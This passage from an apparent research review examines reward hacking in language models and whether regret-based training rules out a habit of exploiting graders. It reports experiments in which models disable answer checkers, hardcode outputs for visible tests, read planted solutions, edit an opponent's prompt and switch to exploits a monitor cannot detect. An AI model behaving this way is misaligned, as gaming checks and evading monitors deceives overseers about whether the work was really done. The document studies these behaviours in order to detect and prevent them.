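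Training used grids with two characters, and the tests used three to five. With three characters, the model produced valid plans 51.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% after training with one randomly chosen configuration and 14.8% before training. With five characters, the figures were 18.7%, 15.1% and 1.4%. When the untrained model, rather than the current one, chose the settings, the three-character result fell to 45.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that training improved the model's ability to diagnose its own weaknesses. The untrained model had at first put its whole budget into small grids.

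More information did not always help. Telling the model about its reward function and learning algorithm reduced the three-character result to 38.8%. The experimenters compared six versions of the instructions on the test tasks and reported the best, so the true advantage is probably somewhat smaller than the reported one.

This method doesn't estimate regret or offer any guarantee. A program supplied the reward by checking each plan and comparing its length with that of the best solution. The tests counted valid and optimal plans separately from that reward. The model could not change the reward or the tests, which rules out the simplest way of cheating. But if the checking program had contained a flaw, the model could still have chosen settings where that flaw was common.

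### Filtering out faulty tasks

Held-out benchmarks measure whether a model improved on other tasks, but not whether its training rewarded correct answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured this directly. A proposer wrote Python programs and earned a higher reward the more often a solver failed to predict their output. The solver was rewarded for predicting the correct output in some training runs, and for agreeing with its own other answers to the same question in others. A filter could reject any program that failed to run or gave different outputs when run twice.

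With the filter, the solver's accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.71 when the reward depended on the correct output, and to 0.67 when it depended on agreement. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 0.01 under both rewards. The solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time, so its training reward was close to 1 while its accuracy was close to 0. The other solver failed because the outputs of many programs depended on chance, which made the supposedly correct answer uninformative. In a simpler programming language without such ambiguity, that solver no longer collapsed.

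When the filter let through just 5% of faulty programs, the gap between the agreement reward and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the validation tasks held up, so ordinary tests did not yet detect the damage. Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on which tasks enter training than on the design of the reward. In UED terms, the filter restricts the level space to levels where the reward is meaningful. Their proposer optimized for difficulty, so the experiment doesn't show whether one that optimized for regret would have produced fewer faulty tasks.

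### How common is regret?

Most systems that generate tasks for language models don't use regret. Li and colleagues classify methods for adapting environments by whether they change the parameters of a simulated world, the difficulty of tasks or the variety of environments, and have no category for regret. *Search Self-play* (2025) rewards its task writer for the solver's failure rate. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) similarly sets the task writer and solver against each other in a zero-sum game. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) favors tasks of medium difficulty that pass a quality check.

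*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, treats regret and learnability as serving the same purpose. The two measures give the same score to tasks that the model has mastered, but not to tasks it has never solved. The table shows each measure's score for pass-or-fail tasks, where *p* is the success rate, assuming that every solvable task has some policy that always passes.

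| Measure | Impossible | Solvable, never solved | Solved half the time | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Failure rate, 1 − *p* | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Medium difficulty, 1 − 2\|*p* − 0.5\| | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Learnability, *p*(1 − *p*) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Best attempt minus average, as in eva | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gain from a perfect hint, as in SPADE | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

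Failure rate matches regret once a filter removes the impossible tasks, and *Search Self-play* uses roughly this kind of filter. The filter keeps a question only if the solver can answer it when given the documents that the task writer found, much as SPADE's hint shows that a task is solvable. A language model judges whether the answer is correct, so the filter can keep a question with a wrong answer if the judge accepts it.

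## Exploitation habits that carry over from task to task

Filters catch many faulty tasks before a model trains on them, but rarely all. A model that earns reward from a faulty task may learn to exploit only that fault, or it may learn a broader habit of looking for faults in whatever scores it and carry that habit to tasks outside the level space.

### Telling a disposition from a trick

An **exploitation disposition** is a policy's tendency to look for and use loopholes, including kinds that were not in its training. Policies can have this tendency to different degrees. Like the definition of goal misgeneralization, this definition refers only to behavior, so a model can have the disposition without wanting anything.

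A loophole is a property of the environment, so a test program that accepts wrong answers has one even if no policy ever uses it. A policy that does use it may only have memorized an exploit, meaning a trick specific to one flaw. A proxy goal also differs from an exploitation disposition. The mouse that runs to the corner does so whether or not the corner earns any reward, whereas a mouse with an exploitation disposition would leave the corner for any cell that the reward function rewarded by mistake.

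| Test | Policy with a memorized exploit | Policy with a proxy goal | Policy with an exploitation disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task, familiar kind of loophole | Uses the loophole | Pursues its goal, whether or not that earns reward | Uses the loophole |
| New task, new kind of loophole | Does not use it | Pursues its goal, whether or not that earns reward | Often uses it |

Using a familiar trick on a new task is weak evidence that a model is disposed to exploit loopholes. The best evidence is that it exploits a new kind of loophole on a new task when nobody has asked it to look for one. An experimenter also has to test the same model before training, because many models exploit some loopholes from the start, and separately measure its ability to find loopholes, because a model may leave one alone only because it can't find it.

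### A small share of bad examples

Early experiments showed that learning to hack on some tasks could increase hacking on others. In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, optimizing GPT-3.5 Turbo for reward on exploitable data sets made it hack 2.6 times as often on data sets it had not trained on. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to imitate examples of hacks that did little harm, after which its hacking rate on unseen, higher-stakes tasks rose from 28% to 78%.

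*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when bad examples get into the training data by accident. The model must solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining some numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the program that checks the answer, and it can rewrite both. The training reward is 1 if the check passes. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle. A computer can calculate both rewards exactly, so the experimenters could count hacks without human judgment.

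They first collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, and followed the common practice of keeping only those that passed the check. But o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle, so about 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining solutions (fewer than 200) were hacks. Smaller models learned to imitate these solutions and then went through reinforcement learning with the flawed check as their reward.

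Without the imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them. After imitating the solutions, it learned to hack in 96.3% of its answers, or 85.0% when the experimenters sampled its answers with more randomness. Its hacking stayed near zero when they removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning.

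Other models were less susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever hacked even after imitating the same solutions, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate depended on the proportion of hacks among the solutions, however, and reached about 80% when only 100 of 2,000 solutions (5%) were hacks.

Khalifa and colleagues then tested three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, and another language model judged which solutions cheated. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The share reached 17% for Qwen3-8B. On a harder set of problems, the three models cheated in 10% to 14% of passing solutions.

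The method of cheating changed as well. In the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the check. On HumanEval, the models wrote programs that returned the expected answers to the visible tests without computing them. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had generalized a disposition to exploit rewards rather than a specific technique.

This is a reasonable interpretation, but the test was fairly close to the training, with the same two-file layout and nearly the same instructions, and the models may have already known the second trick. The share of cheating solutions could also have risen because training made the models worse at honest programming, so that fewer honest solutions passed, but this is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If a model starts with 3 cheating solutions for every 97 honest ones, the 97 would have to fall to about 5 for the share to reach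 0.38. Penalizing hacks in the puzzles also reduced the share on HumanEval from 0.38 to 0.15, which links the cheating there to what the model had learned in the puzzles.

### Loopholes held out of training

*Investigating reward hacking*, by EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, describes a more direct test. The group assembled about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole, fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of those kinds, and tested them on the other 13. To separate ability from inclination, it ran the test both with and without asking the models to look for exploits.

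| Model after fine-tuning | Exploits when asked | Exploits when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Under 5% |

The two models were about equally able to exploit unfamiliar loopholes, but the same fine-tuning made only GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, do so often without being asked. Even GPT-OSS mostly learned to use exploits it could already find on request, and rarely gained kinds it couldn't find before.

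EleutherAI had first tried to produce hacking through reinforcement learning, using Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Despite many variations in the training, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the instructions told them to look for exploits. Some apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the task, with bugs that weak tests had missed.

Qwen 3 models can nevertheless learn a single exploit quickly. In *Steering RL training*, Qwen3-4B trained on programming problems where it could overwrite the function that evaluated its answers. It learned to do this within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run, and then hacked 79% of the time. A high rate of hacking in training can therefore come from one rewarded exploit, and does not establish that the model has a general disposition to hack.

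A later EleutherAI experiment suggests that reinforcement learning depends heavily on what a model can already do. The group trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 73,000 documents about reward hacking, including about 3,000 on the exploits in its own collection, and released the result as *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*. When asked to hack, this model succeeded in 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the original. Although the documents described many kinds of exploit, the model mostly used the same three that the original favored. During reinforcement learning, it reached near-total exploitation within tens of steps, but only on problem sets where those three kinds of loophole were common.

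### When the loopholes change

A model's response to changes in the reward can also reveal what it has learned. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. A complete set of tests supplied the true reward. An answer counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete set and less than 0.1 on the complete one.

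Beigi and colleagues repeatedly questioned the model about a fixed set of solutions during training and had other language models rate its replies. After about 27 steps, the model could judge whether a solution was correct; after 47, it could predict what the tests would accept; and after 103, it could explain how a wrong solution could pass. They call these three abilities together PRIME, an abbreviation of their paper's title. Hacking did not reach a sustained rate of 25% until step 164.

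PRIME predicted hacking before it was visible. Among versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high PRIME scores hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later. Suppressing the corresponding activity patterns in the network reduced hacking by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary coding accuracy, but it also caused more ordinary failures.

At about step 180, when the hacking rate was 0.40, the experimenters made copies of the model and continued training them with different rewards. They did not tell the models about the change.

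| Reward after step 180 | Effect on hacking |
|---|---|
| Flawed tests with two of the three loopholes closed | Shifts to the remaining loophole, which accounts for 85–91% of hacks |
| Complete tests | Falls from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps, then to 0.03 |
| Complete tests for 80 steps, then the original flawed tests | Returns to 0.25 in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time |
| Random rewards | Falls to between 0.04 and 0.07 |

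The correct reward stopped most of the hacking without removing the abilities behind it. The PRIME score, the share of a fixed set of hacks on which the model showed all three abilities, stayed at about 0.73 under the complete tests. Under random rewards, it fell from 0.74 toward its early level of 0.15. This makes sense because knowing what a test accepts also helps a model that solves problems honestly, while random rewards make that knowledge useless.

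These results do not show that the model would use a new kind of loophole. All three loopholes were open during the first 180 steps, so a model that had memorized three exploits could also switch to whichever one still worked. Memorization could also explain the fast return, because the first 164 steps included discovering the exploits. In either case, 80 steps of mostly honest behavior under a correct reward were a poor guide to what the model would do when the flaws came back.

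### From code to conversation

Most of the evidence comes from programming, where exploits are easy to check. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares hacking in code with two common faults of chat models: sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and length bias, the habit of padding answers because a reward model favors long ones.

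The language model Llama-2-7B was trained to exploit a fixed reward model while avoiding detection by a second network, the auditor. After training in one domain, the model attempted tasks in all three. The table gives its hacking rate in each domain as a percentage.

| Domain used for training | Code | Sycophancy | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 36.2 | 8.1 |
| Code | 61.3 | 58.7 | 31.4 |
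| Sycophancy | 28.3 | 72.4 | 35.2 |
| Length bias | 22.6 | 41.8 | 52.3 |
| All three | 59.7 | 68.9 | 78.1 |

Training in any one domain increased hacking in the other two. Training on code raised sycophancy by 22.5 percentage points, although the model had never received a reward for sycophancy. Training in all three domains produced much more padding than any single domain did, but slightly less sycophancy than training on sycophancy alone and slightly less code hacking than training on code alone.

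A shared technique probably doesn't explain the transfer between code and chat. An auditor trained to detect sycophancy scored 0.77 at detecting length bias but only 0.58 at detecting code hacks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reward model apparently processed the code exploits quite differently from the other two.

However, the experiment was designed to produce exploitation by giving the model extra reward for evading the auditor, which ordinary training does not do. The comparison also lacks a model trained for equally long with a sound reward, so some of the increase in sycophancy might come from reinforcement learning in general, or from damage to the model, rather than from learning to exploit.

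Two other experiments found qualified evidence of transfer beyond ordinary programming. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026), models fine-tuned on reward hacks also exploited flawed scoring in a text-based game. A Qwen model trained on a mixture of hacks and other examples exploited the scoring in 45% of its actions, more than one trained only on hacks. A Llama model showed weaker transfer. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models to find loopholes in real regulations. On invented rule sets, the best version found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes than models trained directly on those rule sets. Finding loopholes was the assigned task, so this result shows a transferable skill more than an inclination to exploit.

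### Comparisons between released models

Training experiments can reveal causes, but they mostly use small models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from major AI companies on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data or searching through logs. The models could always solve the tasks honestly, but they could also take shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a nearby file or making up an intermediate result.

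The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly by imitating examples, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning.

| Type of job | Hacking rate, V3 | Hacking rate, R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log analysis | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Performance optimization | 0.7% | 15.8% |
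| Reconstruction from several files | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Overall | 0.6% | 13.9% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the overall rates are 0.1–2.6% and 10.0–18.5%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. R1-Zero's rate was similar across four quite different types of job, as one would expect from a disposition. Its success rate was 81.2%, not far above V3's 77.8%, so a large difference in ability is not the obvious cause. Thaman cautions that all of the later training differed, not just the use of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero may also have encountered similar shortcuts in training, in which case these kinds of loophole were not new to it.

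A model that rarely hacks easy tasks can still be disposed to hack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never hacked the standard tasks, but they hacked 1.8% and 1.2% of harder versions with the same shortcuts available. Each increase is too small to be conclusive on its own, but all 13 models hacked more often on the harder versions. Restricting file access and protecting the scoring reduced the average hacking rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in task success.

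Newer agents hack much more on some tasks than on others. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked most often, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 least often, at 20.8%. Averaged across models, the rate was 82.5% for one family of tasks and 16.3% for another. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), all 17 models hacked at least three of 38 tasks. They hacked in 30.5% of attempts at research-pipeline tasks but in only 2.9% of attempts at the rest. A model's rate on one benchmark therefore does not measure a fixed, general disposition to hack.

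### Resistance and imitation

A model that resists hacking in one setting can still learn it in another. Llama-3.1-8B had resisted in *Countdown-Code*, but in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained it on documents about how testing software works. It then learned to hack during reinforcement learning on programming problems with three loopholes, as did three other models. Each model tended to settle on one exploit, which looks more like learning a trick than searching for flaws in general.

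The same researchers tested whether other models would copy these exploits. They showed each model solutions to other problems, written by a model that had learned to hack, then asked it to write its own program. With ten such solutions as references, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9% of its programs and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. When the references came from a model that used a different exploit, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was only 18.6%. These figures do not measure a disposition to exploit, because the rate of copying depended strongly on the particular exploit and the copying involved no training. They do show that models can copy an exploit that their own training never rewarded.

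### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A disposition that carries over between tasks might arise because a model bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this **reward-seeking** and distinguish it from reward hacking. A model may reward hack by always skipping difficult tests out of narrow habit, without considering the grader, while a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes that good behavior earns reward.

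Their method fine-tunes two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents describe graders that prefer one coding style and company leaders who prefer another. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use the first style. For example, if the first copy uses it in 90% of its programs and the second in 10%, the gap is 80 percentage points, and the model is mostly following the graders' preferences.

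The experimenters applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as the run continued, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In one test of honesty, a model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether a late version kept the promise much more than they affected whether an early version did.

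They also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack. The training had raised GPT-OSS 120B's grader gap from 33 to 86 points but had changed Kimi K2.5's far less. Redwood had independently judged that Kimi had learned hacking less strongly. Training on exploitable rewards can therefore make some models much more sensitive to the grader, which could lead them to find loopholes of any kind, while others learn something narrower.

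### How general is the disposition?

The GPT-OSS models provide the clearest evidence of an exploitation habit that extends to new kinds of loophole. This habit also seems hard to prevent by shaping a model's character beforehand. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of GPT-OSS 20B to follow a set of rules or values, then gave them exploitable coding tasks. The earlier training did not stop them from learning to hack or from hacking on other coding benchmarks.

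Qwen2.5 models that learned to hack arithmetic puzzles went on to hack ordinary programming problems, using a different method. The results for Qwen 3 are mixed, with moderate transfer in *Countdown-Code* but little unprompted use of held-out loopholes in EleutherAI's test. Neither model size nor family reliably predicts the outcome. What a model learns before reinforcement learning seems to matter a great deal. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents discussing a model's tendency to hack, without demonstrating any hacks, could make it hack more or less often.

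There is good evidence that reward hacking transfers between coding tasks, at least in susceptible models. The evidence for transfer from code to ordinary conversation is weaker because it comes mainly from one experiment with an old model trained to evade detection. Hacking also does not always lead to wider misconduct. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that open models consistently learned to hack, but misbehaved seriously in only some tests of other conduct. Hacking is therefore best described as a tendency that some models acquire after training on exploitable rewards and that is strongest on tasks similar to those where it was rewarded.

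## Does a regret guarantee rule out a habit of exploitation?

A policy with an exploitation disposition loses true return wherever an exploit is worth less than honest work. A policy with low true regret can't lose much return on any level in Θ, so a strong enough guarantee might seem to exclude the disposition. The argument has three premises:

1. The trained policy has a true regret of at most ε on every level in Θ.
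2. Some levels in Θ contain loopholes, and the training reward gives exploits there only what they are truly worth.
3. A policy with an exploitation disposition would exploit some of these loopholes, at a cost of more than ε.

If all three are true, the trained policy lacks the disposition.

Premise 2 describes levels where the policy can still cheat but gains nothing by it. Suppose a coding task includes a test file that the policy can edit so that any program passes. The designer can leave that file in place but calculate the reward from a separate copy of the tests. A policy with a habit of editing tests will then edit the file but get no reward for doing so.

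Where the premises hold, the argument tightly limits exploitation. In the earlier worked example, honest behavior on a loophole level had a true return of 0.6 and the exploit had 0. A policy that exploits with probability *q* therefore has a true regret of 0.6*q*, so an ε of 0.01 limits *q* to about 1.7%. With the faulty reward, the same ε required the policy to exploit at least 97.5% of the time.

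### Can training reach the bound?

Current methods do not reliably produce a policy that satisfies premise 1. Even in small mazes, some of the mice that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on high-regret levels had blind spots. In larger environments, the adversary can only roughly estimate regret.

Most of these estimates miss solvable tasks that the policy always fails. If a policy always exploits a task's loophole and always scores 0 under the correct reward, the adversary cannot distinguish the task from an impossible one and selects other tasks, even though the true regret is 0.6.

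Irreducible regret causes a different problem. In Wordle, the player has a few guesses to find a secret five-letter word. Suppose the best honest play with two guesses succeeds 5% of the time, whatever the word. For any particular word, some policy would guess it immediately by luck, so the best achievable return is 1 and the honest policy's regret is 0.95. A policy that cheats and earns nothing has a regret of 1, which is only slightly worse.

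If Θ contains such games, no policy can keep its largest regret below 0.95. Minimax regret then permits a regret of up to 0.95 on every other level. A policy could play Wordle honestly, exploit every loophole in its coding tasks with a regret of 0.6 on each, and still satisfy minimax regret. The refinement that Beukman and colleagues proposed would help, because it first settles the policy's behavior in Wordle and then reduces regret on the coding tasks.

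### Planting loopholes on purpose

Premise 2 requires much less than a complete list of loopholes. The designer can add known loopholes to ordinary tasks and detect their use automatically. A designer who could score every loophole correctly would have little need for this argument, since no exploit would increase reward.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built a test of this kind from 21 text games. They gave language models access to a simulated file system alongside each game and planted four kinds of loophole:

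- **Hidden solution.** A file contains the answer, such as the secret word in Wordle.
- **Logical bug.** The game's source code contains a visible mistake. In Wordle, for example, the game fills out a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word.
- **Prompt reading.** A file reveals the private instructions of the model's opponent.
- **Prompt editing.** Anything the model writes to a certain file appears in what its opponent reads.

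A program records a hack when the model opens the hidden file, uses the bug or writes to the opponent's file, so nobody has to judge the model's behavior afterward. Twelve models each played every game in five series of three. The table gives the percentage of series with at least one hack for four of the models and the average for all 12.

| Model | Hidden solution | Logical bug | Prompt reading | Prompt editing |
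|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60.0 | 5.7 |
| Average of 12 models | 12.7 | 34.8 | 17.5 | 3.8 |

A model's hacking rate for one kind of loophole poorly predicted its rate for another. Of all the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bugs least but edited its opponent's prompt by far the most. Low regret on levels with one kind of planted loophole may therefore be weak evidence of low regret on levels with other kinds, although none of these models had trained on the planted loopholes.

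In further experiments with five of the models, most hacked more as the games became harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, those that hacked once almost always hacked again. Hiding the solution more thoroughly also reduced hacking. Two models read the solution every time when their instructions gave its location, but never when they had to find it themselves.

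*Hack-Verifiable Environments* measured hacking but did not change the game's reward, so a win by cheating still counted as a win. To satisfy premise 2, a designer would also have to cancel the reward whenever the program records a hack. This could punish innocent behavior, because a model may open a file without using it to cheat.

Planting loopholes in a benchmark takes little work, and testing models on them is cheap. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) uses a script to copy each task's reference solution and tests into a folder that the model can open, along with a note describing the contents. The script converted all 89 tasks of Terminal Bench, a benchmark of practical programming work. Testing five models under five sets of instructions took 2,225 attempts and cost about $2,500, or just over a dollar per attempt.

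GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks without a warning, in 15.9% after a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, and never when the instructions named the folder as off limits. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7%, 59.8% and 16.3% of tasks under the same three conditions.

### Loopholes that nobody planted

The program detects only planted hacks. A model that finds a weakness in the original task counts as honest, so Roth and colleagues describe their coding results as a lower bound. In training, exploiting such weaknesses would still earn reward.

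*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when the reward penalizes only one kind of exploit. The experiment used number puzzles from *Countdown-Code*, where a model can cheat by disabling the check, removing the rule that it must use each number exactly once, or substituting an easier puzzle. A monitor detected every case of disabling the check and no cases of the other two. Qwen3-8B initially cheated 4.7% of the time, including 1.6% by removing the rule. After training with a penalty for detected cheating, it never disabled the check, but it removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. The size of the penalty made little difference.

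Someone who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer hacked. Removing the rule still earned full reward, which violates premise 2, so this is not a counterexample to the argument. But it shows that a policy can stop using one kind of exploit without becoming less inclined to use others.

Developers usually try to close loopholes instead of keeping them and correcting the reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi trained two language models. Before training, an AI agent repeatedly searched the environments for ways to cheat, and the developers used its findings to repair the environments. Detected hacking stayed below 2% throughout training. For some coding tasks, a grader also canceled the reward when it confirmed that an answer came from a leaked source.

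Closing a loophole keeps training from rewarding its use, but it also removes a level where an exploiting policy would have lost reward. If the developers closed every loophole in Θ, a policy that never cheats and one that cheats at every opportunity would behave the same way on every level in Θ. The regret guarantee could then hold in full even if the trained policy were disposed to cheat.

### Exploits that escape the bound

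Premise 3 fails if exploits lower the true reward too little. With an ε of 0.01, a policy could use an exploit that lowers the reward by 0.005 on every attempt, or one that lowers it by 0.6 about 1.7% of the time, roughly 170 times in 10,000 tasks. Copying a reference solution may not lower the true reward if that reward depends only on the quality of the program, so the designer has to decide whether the copying itself counts as a loss.

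A policy might have a habit that does only minor harm in training on Θ but much more damage in a setting with higher stakes. As an example of minor harm, Marklund and colleagues describe a robot that knocks over a vase.

A policy may also exploit loopholes only in response to a particular cue. Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence to the training instructions explaining how to override the check in their number puzzles. Two models learned to override it nearly 100% of the time, but almost stopped when the sentence was removed. A cue could also work against a designer who plants every loophole in a folder with the same name, because a policy could learn to leave that folder alone and still exploit loopholes elsewhere.

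Other models hack regardless of the cue. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned to exploit a grader while its instructions cast it as a programmer. It hacked at a rate of 49.8% under those instructions and 53.6% under instructions absent from its training that explicitly prohibited hacking. Planted loopholes would expose such a policy, as premise 3 requires. The argument therefore works against indiscriminate exploitation but not against exploitation that depends on features absent from Θ.

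### Two policies with the same regret

Even a perfect guarantee leaves this gap. A policy's behavior affects its largest regret only through its returns on the levels in Θ, so two policies with the same returns on those levels have the same largest regret, whatever they do on other levels.

Suppose Θ contains clean tasks and tasks with planted loopholes, all with correct rewards. Policy A always works honestly. Policy B behaves exactly like A in every situation that can arise in these tasks, but looks for exploits in any unfamiliar situation. Both then encounter a grader outside Θ with a new kind of loophole and an unfamiliar layout.

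| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True return on clean tasks in Θ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| True return on planted loopholes in Θ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Largest true regret over Θ | 0 | 0 |
| Score from the new grader | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| True return with the new grader | 0.6 | 0 |

Both policies have zero regret, so minimax regret doesn't distinguish between them. Average return, maximin, learnability and the refinement by Beukman and colleagues don't either, because they too depend only on performance on levels in Θ.

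The construction requires the new grader to look different from everything in Θ. As long as policy B receives the same observations as on a familiar level, it has to act the same way, so it works honestly. The guarantee therefore covers some behavior outside Θ, up to the point where the policy observes something new. But a new kind of loophole often comes with new files, tools or instructions, which can reveal the difference from the start.

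Policy B also shows that the argument's conclusion depends on what "disposition" means. If the word covers only habits that appear somewhere in Θ, the argument is valid but doesn't exclude policy B. If it also covers habits that appear only with new graders, premise 3 is false, because policy B has such a habit yet never exploits anything in Θ.

### What decides between them

Training could produce either of the two policies, depending on the network's inductive bias and what it has already learned, and the theorems about minimax regret address neither factor. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can do equally well in training but compute their answers differently and so generalize differently. It concludes that ordinary testing can't provide enough assurance of safety.

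One reason to expect policy A is that always working honestly seems simpler than policy B, which has to recognize whether a situation is familiar and behave differently if it is not. In Elliott and colleagues' model of learning, the simpler policy is favored when both have the same regret. However, language models don't start from nothing. If a model already has a habit of exploiting graders, learning where the habit isn't rewarded may be a smaller change than losing it.

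Experiments confirm that a model's initial behavior affects which exploits it learns. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied models that learned mathematics from the verdicts of an AI judge. To predict which kinds of wrong answer training would amplify, it used two quantities that do not appear in a regret bound: how often the model already produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it.

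Training history can have effects that don't show in a model's current behavior. When Beigi and colleagues retrained a hacking model with a correct reward, it almost stopped hacking, but it quickly resumed when the faulty reward returned. A model that had never hacked might hack just as rarely under the correct reward, yet respond differently to the same faulty one.

Changing the learning procedure can also change the result, even if the reward stays the same. Ward and colleagues added two groups of artificial neurons to Qwen3-8B, let detected hacks modify only one of them, and removed that group after training. Hacking fell almost to zero, including the kinds that the monitor could not detect, and the share of puzzles that the model solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The penalty, which used the same monitor, produced a model that hacked in undetected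 ways.

Researchers can't yet predict such effects reliably. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) notes that standard training shapes behavior fairly dependably in situations like those in training, but that behavior in new situations has repeatedly surprised researchers.

### Adding more graders

A defender of the theory can reply that Θ was too small. If Θ included a level with the new grader, policy B would have a true regret of 0.6 on that level, and an adversary that found the level would keep offering it until the policy stopped exploiting the grader. This would work even if such graders were extremely rare among the available levels. A designer could therefore add many kinds of grader and let the adversary concentrate on those that the policy still exploits.

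This is the best case for using UED against exploitation. The amplification that trained mice to find cheese away from the corner would train a policy not to cheat. This works only if the rewards are correct, because with a faulty reward the same adversary would train the policy to exploit it.

Adding graders excludes more policies, but never all those that exploit something outside Θ. For any finite set of graders, someone can construct another policy B that behaves well on all of them and exploits a new one. The defense therefore relies on the prediction that, as graders become more varied, a general habit of honest work becomes easier to learn than a long list of places where cheating fails.

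Planted loopholes may not provide enough variety. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, models soon exhausted the loopholes planted in artificial rules. Real regulations had several interacting weaknesses, and training kept producing new exploits after the experimenters closed earlier ones. A policy that exploits none of the planted loopholes may still exploit combinations of rules that no designer thought to plant.

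### An experiment to test the defense

Whether honesty generalizes to new graders is an empirical question. An experiment could combine the planted loopholes of *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* with the comparison of training methods by Abdel Sadek and colleagues:

1. **Starting model.** Begin with a model that already exploits several kinds of loophole, so that there is a habit to remove.
2. **Loopholes.** Plant about 20 kinds in coding tasks. Use half of them in training and reserve the rest for testing.
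3. **Share of loophole levels.** Vary the share α of training tasks with a loophole, for example from 0.1% to 10%, and include 0 for comparison. The smallest share in the mouse experiments, 0.001%, would be impractical. At 1,568 tasks per training step, the number in *MiMo-V2.6*, it would produce about one loophole task every 64 steps.
4. **Selection.** Choose tasks at random in some runs and by regret in others, with the same total amount of computation. The reference solutions show that a full score is possible on every task, so the experimenter would not have to estimate the best achievable return.
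5. **Reward.** In some runs, cancel the reward for any exploit. In others, let exploits pay, to test whether regret-based selection also teaches cheating faster.
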